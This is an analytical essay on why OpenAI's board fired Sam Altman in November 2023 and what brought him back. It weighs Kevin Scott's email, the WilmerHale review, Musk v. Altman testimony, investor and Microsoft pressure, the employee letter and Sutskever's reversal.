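Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another explanation for the firing in an email to Nadella and other executives on the morning of Sunday 19 November. He blamed two grievances of Sutskever's. The first was that the success of ChatGPT had sent more staff and GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to OpenAI's product teams, which competed with its researchers for both. The second was that Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research on new models. Scott thought Sutskever had taken this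 very hard. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) identified the email as a document from Musk v. Altman, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, on the Indian media-industry site Indiantelevision.com, printed it in full.

Scott cited effective altruism to explain why the other directors had listened to Sutskever. Two of them, he wrote, were "effective altruism folks" who would like endless money to build advanced AI "just to study and ponder". He also thought none of the directors had enough experience of running things to see that firing Altman would make their problems worse.

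The email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed that weekend but weaker evidence of the board's motives. Scott first heard about the decision when Murati called him and Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. He wrote that she sounded as if a truck had run over her. He apparently had no idea that she had supplied much of the evidence, so he overestimated how much depended on Sutskever's resentment. Hagey reports that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct the company's research, and that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman around then, which supports part of Scott's explanation. But Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no such rivalry with Pachocki.

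The law firm WilmerHale also attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). This can be reconciled with Toner's statement that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. A director may have no objection to a particular model or the pace of releases, and still object to being told that a safety board has approved something when it hasn't.

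Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, made the same distinction in court. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyer still had to prove those facts, but the principle applies however dangerous one thinks AI is.

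Safety still mattered to the directors because it made their distrust more urgent. McCauley testified that they increasingly doubted the nonprofit's ability to oversee the business just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The directors and their critics probably did disagree about how much caution AI requires. But evidence released since 2023 gives little support to Khosla's claim that the directors fired Altman because they feared the technology. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that Toner also rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board.

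### Was the firing justified?

WilmerHale came closest to an outside judgment on this. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

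Conduct that doesn't oblige a board to fire someone may still justify firing him, so headlines saying the review had cleared Altman were too simple. OpenAI never published the full report, and Fortune (2024) noted that the company did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Readers therefore can't check which accusations WilmerHale examined or whether it believed them. The new board, which took over as part of the deal to bring Altman back, commissioned the review and decided what to release.

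Musk v. Altman made more of the evidence public, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to fire him. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) called this a verdict "essentially on a technicality".

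## How much the supporters did to bring Altman back

Only the old board could give Altman his job back. On the evening of Sunday 19 November its members refused and appointed Shear, but two days later they gave in. Outsiders could try to influence them by posting in public, advising Altman in private, using their money, or offering the staff jobs elsewhere. The timing helps show which of these mattered, because pressure the directors had withstood by Sunday can't by itself explain why they yielded on Tuesday.

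### Public posts

Chesky, Conway, Schmidt and others started posting on Friday. Their posts could have influenced the directors by damaging their reputations, or employees by convincing them that the industry was on their side. There is little sign that the posts changed any director's mind. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), a report on his testimony in Musk v. Altman.

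D'Angelo and McCauley did waver early, but for other reasons. An angry meeting with OpenAI's executives had rattled the directors on Friday, customers were thinking of moving to rival services, and Google was already trying to hire OpenAI's best people. Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday, the two directors phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. The New York Times described the call in a December 2023 investigation based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

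One of Altman's own posts probably did more to bring him back than his admirers' praise. On Saturday he wrote "i love openai employees so much", and Murati and dozens of colleagues replied with coloured hearts. The replies gave the directors a rough idea of how many people might follow him.

Silicon Valley executives also discussed the firing privately, in a WhatsApp group of more than 100 chief executives that included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The group got the message "Sam is out" on Friday, and members posted many questions about what Altman had done. The group spread the news fast, but its members evidently knew no more than anyone else, and the Times did not report that they agreed on a plan.

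### What Chesky and Conway did in private

When the directors told Altman he was fired, he asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but he changed his mind within hours.

Chesky contacted Altman that afternoon, while Altman was still in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, and asked why the board had fired him. Altman said he didn't know. He was toying with the idea of starting a new company, but Chesky and Conway advised him to reconsider. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Chesky said Altman should be ready to "fight back at least a little more". *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Altman later gave Bloomberg Businessweek a similar account of his first instinct.

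This is the best evidence that any of the supporters changed a decision, although it was Altman's decision, not the board's. OpenAI's executives had also encouraged him by demanding that afternoon that the directors resign, which showed him he had a following inside the company. He and Brockman were still talking to investors about a start-up on Saturday, so Chesky and Conway seem to have persuaded him to try for his old job while keeping the new company in reserve.

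On Saturday, more than two dozen supporters gathered at Altman's house in San Francisco and lobbied the board to reinstate him. Murati joined them and told the directors she could no longer serve as interim chief executive, a day after the board had announced her appointment. The board now needed someone else in case its talks with Altman failed.

In a footnote to his January 2025 blog post "Reflections", Altman (2025) thanked Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, who he said stood out among the many people who had helped. He wrote that they had worked "around the clock for days", used their networks "for everything needed" and stopped him "from making several mistakes". He added, "I am reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help."

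Altman, whom they had helped, gave this praise more than a year later in a note of thanks. He did not say what the mistakes were, so nobody else can judge whether avoiding them made a difference. His claim is also about the company's survival, not about whether the directors would have taken him back. He knew whose advice he had relied on that weekend, but he was not on the directors' calls and could not directly see what moved them.

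Chesky was a friend of Shear's. After Shear took over on Sunday night, Chesky helped broker conversations between Shear, Altman and the company, according to Rogelberg. Rogelberg does not describe anything that Shear or the directors did differently as a result, though the conversations could have mattered a good deal, because the directors had chosen Shear and presumably listened to him.

### The investors' campaign

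On Sunday morning, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) named Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global among the investors working to reinstate Altman. They also wanted to replace the board and were already considering possible directors, including Bret Taylor. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) added Sequoia Capital to the list. Khosla said publicly that he would back Altman at OpenAI or anywhere else.

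The investors who backed Altman could not outvote the directors, because they had invested in a subsidiary and had no say over the nonprofit that controlled it. They could only pressure the directors financially, by refusing to invest more, funding a rival company, or letting the employees' share sale collapse.

Threats like these work best on people who think their job is to protect the company's value. When executives warned the old board on Friday that it was destroying OpenAI, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A director who believed that would not have reinstated Altman to save an $86 billion valuation. The investors' campaign peaked on Sunday, but the directors still appointed Shear that evening.

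Sutskever might have been more sensitive to money, since he had a large stake in OpenAI. In his sworn pretrial deposition, a lawyer for Musk asked whether he had worried that Saturday about losing it. "I was not concerned," he said. His own lawyer did not let him say what the stake was worth at the time, but he told the court in May 2026 that it had reached about $7 billion. His denial is weak evidence, because people rarely admit to acting for money, but no other evidence contradicts it.

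Microsoft's decision on Sunday night to hire Altman left the venture capital firms worse off. An article in Fortune (2023) called them perhaps the biggest losers, naming Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive. They could no longer fund Altman's next company if he worked inside Microsoft, and their OpenAI shares might become worthless without him, so they had even more reason to want him back at OpenAI.

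The article's writer also understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the employee letter, but named neither the firm nor a source. If this is right, the investors put pressure on the board more effectively by helping the staff make demands than by making their own. Their help with the letter would not explain why more than 700 people signed it. Many of them had a payout at stake in the share sale and would have known that without the investors' help.

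Microsoft had more leverage over OpenAI than the other investors did. OpenAI depended on its data centres, and Microsoft had reportedly delivered only a fraction of the cash it had promised. Mollman doubted that OpenAI could keep going without this support, but neither he nor Robison reported that Microsoft threatened to withdraw it. Nadella put pressure on the directors in another way, by offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

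### The threat to leave for Microsoft

On Friday afternoon, within hours of the firing, about 15 OpenAI executives joined a call with the directors from a conference room. The directors said Altman had lied to the board but that they couldn't give details for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a coup. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night.

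The directors didn't resign, and most of the executives stayed for the moment. On Sunday, Altman and his allies tried again, telling the directors that everyone would leave unless the board resigned by 10 a.m. The directors spent the day negotiating and said they could accept Altman's return if both sides agreed on new board members. The two sides couldn't agree on names, on whether Altman should rejoin the board, or on whether a law firm should review his leadership. When the directors chose Shear that evening, Altman left the office in disbelief and told Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft.

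On Friday Nadella phoned D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no, and otherwise spoke only in general terms. The call hurt the board because it left Microsoft with no reason to keep its distance from Altman. By Saturday Nadella was backing Altman's return and had suggested that he come to Microsoft. Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced on X that he was hiring Altman and Brockman, and he invited their colleagues to join them.

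Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had worried employees would leave en masse and had wanted to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. He said he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was therefore protecting Microsoft at least as much as he was helping Altman, since Microsoft would keep OpenAI as a partner if Altman returned and get the people if he didn't.

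The effect on the staff was immediate. Those who resigned could now move together, with the same boss, to a company that had the computers they needed, rather than risk joining one that did not exist yet or apply to a competitor such as Benioff's Salesforce. At 4:30 on Monday morning, a frightened employee woke D'Angelo with a phone call and told him that OpenAI would collapse unless he stepped down within half an hour. He hung up, but more than 700 people signed the letter that day.

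Fortune (2023) concluded that week that the threat of a brain drain had ended the revolt against Altman, and that Nadella had forced the board to give in by guaranteeing everyone a job. The order of events supports this, since the directors rejected demands for Altman's return on Friday and Sunday, and agreed only after the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit and had been offered jobs at Microsoft.

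### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. He badly misjudged how the staff would react. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, published on the LessWrong forum as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he denied Hagey's report that he had expected them to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

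Sutskever learned that weekend how few alternatives the directors had. By his account, they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever did not remember whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

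On Sunday night Sutskever had still not changed his mind. He was one of only about a dozen employees who came to the meeting that Shear called at the office. In the lobby, Brockman's wife, Anna, begged him in tears to reconsider, but he did not respond. Sutskever had conducted the Brockmans' wedding in the same office in 2019. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday morning he had signed the letter and promised on X to do everything he could "to reunite the company".

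Asked at the trial why he had reversed himself, Sutskever said he feared that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He also said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No' for me". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quoted him as saying that he had put his life into OpenAI.

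Sutskever's explanation suggests that he changed sides because of the staff, whose departure was by Monday the main threat to the company's survival. Conway's and Chesky's posts had no obvious part in it, and he had probably not read them. His change of side embarrassed the board but did not give Altman a majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the four remaining votes, and Altman could not return until they gave way.

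### The text thread of 21 November

By Tuesday the two sides were bargaining over who would oversee Altman. He discussed this in a text thread with three Microsoft executives: Nadella, Kevin Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith. The thread later became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. The court first released it with the candidates' names blacked out, and GeekWire went through the unredacted version in May 2026.

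The four men discussed 14 possible directors. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had founded the software company VMware and run Google's cloud business. Altman's side had proposed her to the old board two days earlier. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran of the video game industry, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

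Other names were better received. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Scott called Belinda Johnson, Chesky's former chief operating officer at Airbnb, "great". He also mentioned Emilie Choi, the president of Armstrong's company, Coinbase, and offered, not very seriously, to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself.

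That evening Altman proposed the board that later took over, made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would be chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial", and too risky. Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

The Times had reported that D'Angelo suggested Summers and that Altman liked the idea. These messages correct that account a little, because in them Altman presented the deal to Microsoft as tolerable. He may have been telling each side what it wanted to hear, or he may have liked Summers better than the rest of the deal.

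Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started these discussions. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. One of them asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety had been the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with "the right sort of maturity" to keep it from blowing up.

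Nadella was right about the law, since only the existing directors could elect new ones. But Altman would hardly have asked whether Microsoft could accept the new board if its opinion didn't matter. Altman had a job waiting at Microsoft, and OpenAI could not run without Microsoft's computers. The executives' objections to Greene and Gordon were also plainly commercial and had nothing to do with a charity's need for independent directors. However, Summers joined despite Smith's warning, and none of the 14 candidates was on the first new board. Microsoft had a say in the choice, but the thread does not prove that it had control.

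The old board also influenced the outcome. Altman's side first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, gained a say in choosing the new members and secured an independent investigation. Altman also gave up his demand for a board seat once Summers was part of the deal.

Chesky did not get the board seat that one source had predicted for him that weekend. Skift also cited a report by the journalist Kara Swisher that Altman wanted seats for Microsoft and "some other big names". Chesky was not among the 14 people in the thread. If Altman ever wanted Chesky, his closest ally, as a director, he had apparently dropped the idea by Tuesday. A board that included Chesky would have had trouble calling its investigation of Altman independent.

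### Would he have returned anyway?

Altman would almost certainly have returned without the public posts. The posts encouraged him and his staff, but the employees' revolt did not depend on that encouragement. It had begun on Friday afternoon because the directors would not explain their decision.

Chesky and Conway seem to have mattered more than the other supporters. Without them, Altman might have spent the weekend setting up a start-up and missed the chance to return. But Murati, Nadella and the investors also wanted him back, and two of the directors who had fired him were on the phone with him by Saturday morning, so he would probably have ended up in the same negotiations. Chesky and Conway may have got him there sooner and kept him from demanding too much, but the evidence for this is largely Altman's own account.

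The employees' threat was much closer to indispensable. By Sunday night the directors had already resisted the posts, the investors, an ultimatum and Altman in person at OpenAI's office. In the hours that followed, Microsoft made its public offer and the staff signed the letter. The effects of the two can't be completely separated. Without the offer, the signatories would have been threatening to give up their salaries and the share sale for an uncertain future, and if they hadn't signed, the directors could have believed that only a few dozen people would follow Altman to Microsoft. If the staff had been willing to keep working under Shear, Altman would probably have started work at Microsoft that week.

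Nadella was therefore the outsider who mattered most, even though he would have been content to keep Altman at Microsoft. Without Nadella, some employees would surely still have threatened to quit, as the executives did on Friday, and Khosla was ready to fund a new company. But a start-up could not have promised jobs and computing power to 700 people overnight. On Monday the three remaining directors were still willing to find out whether the staff would leave, and they might have waited to see if the staff's only alternative had been a start-up.
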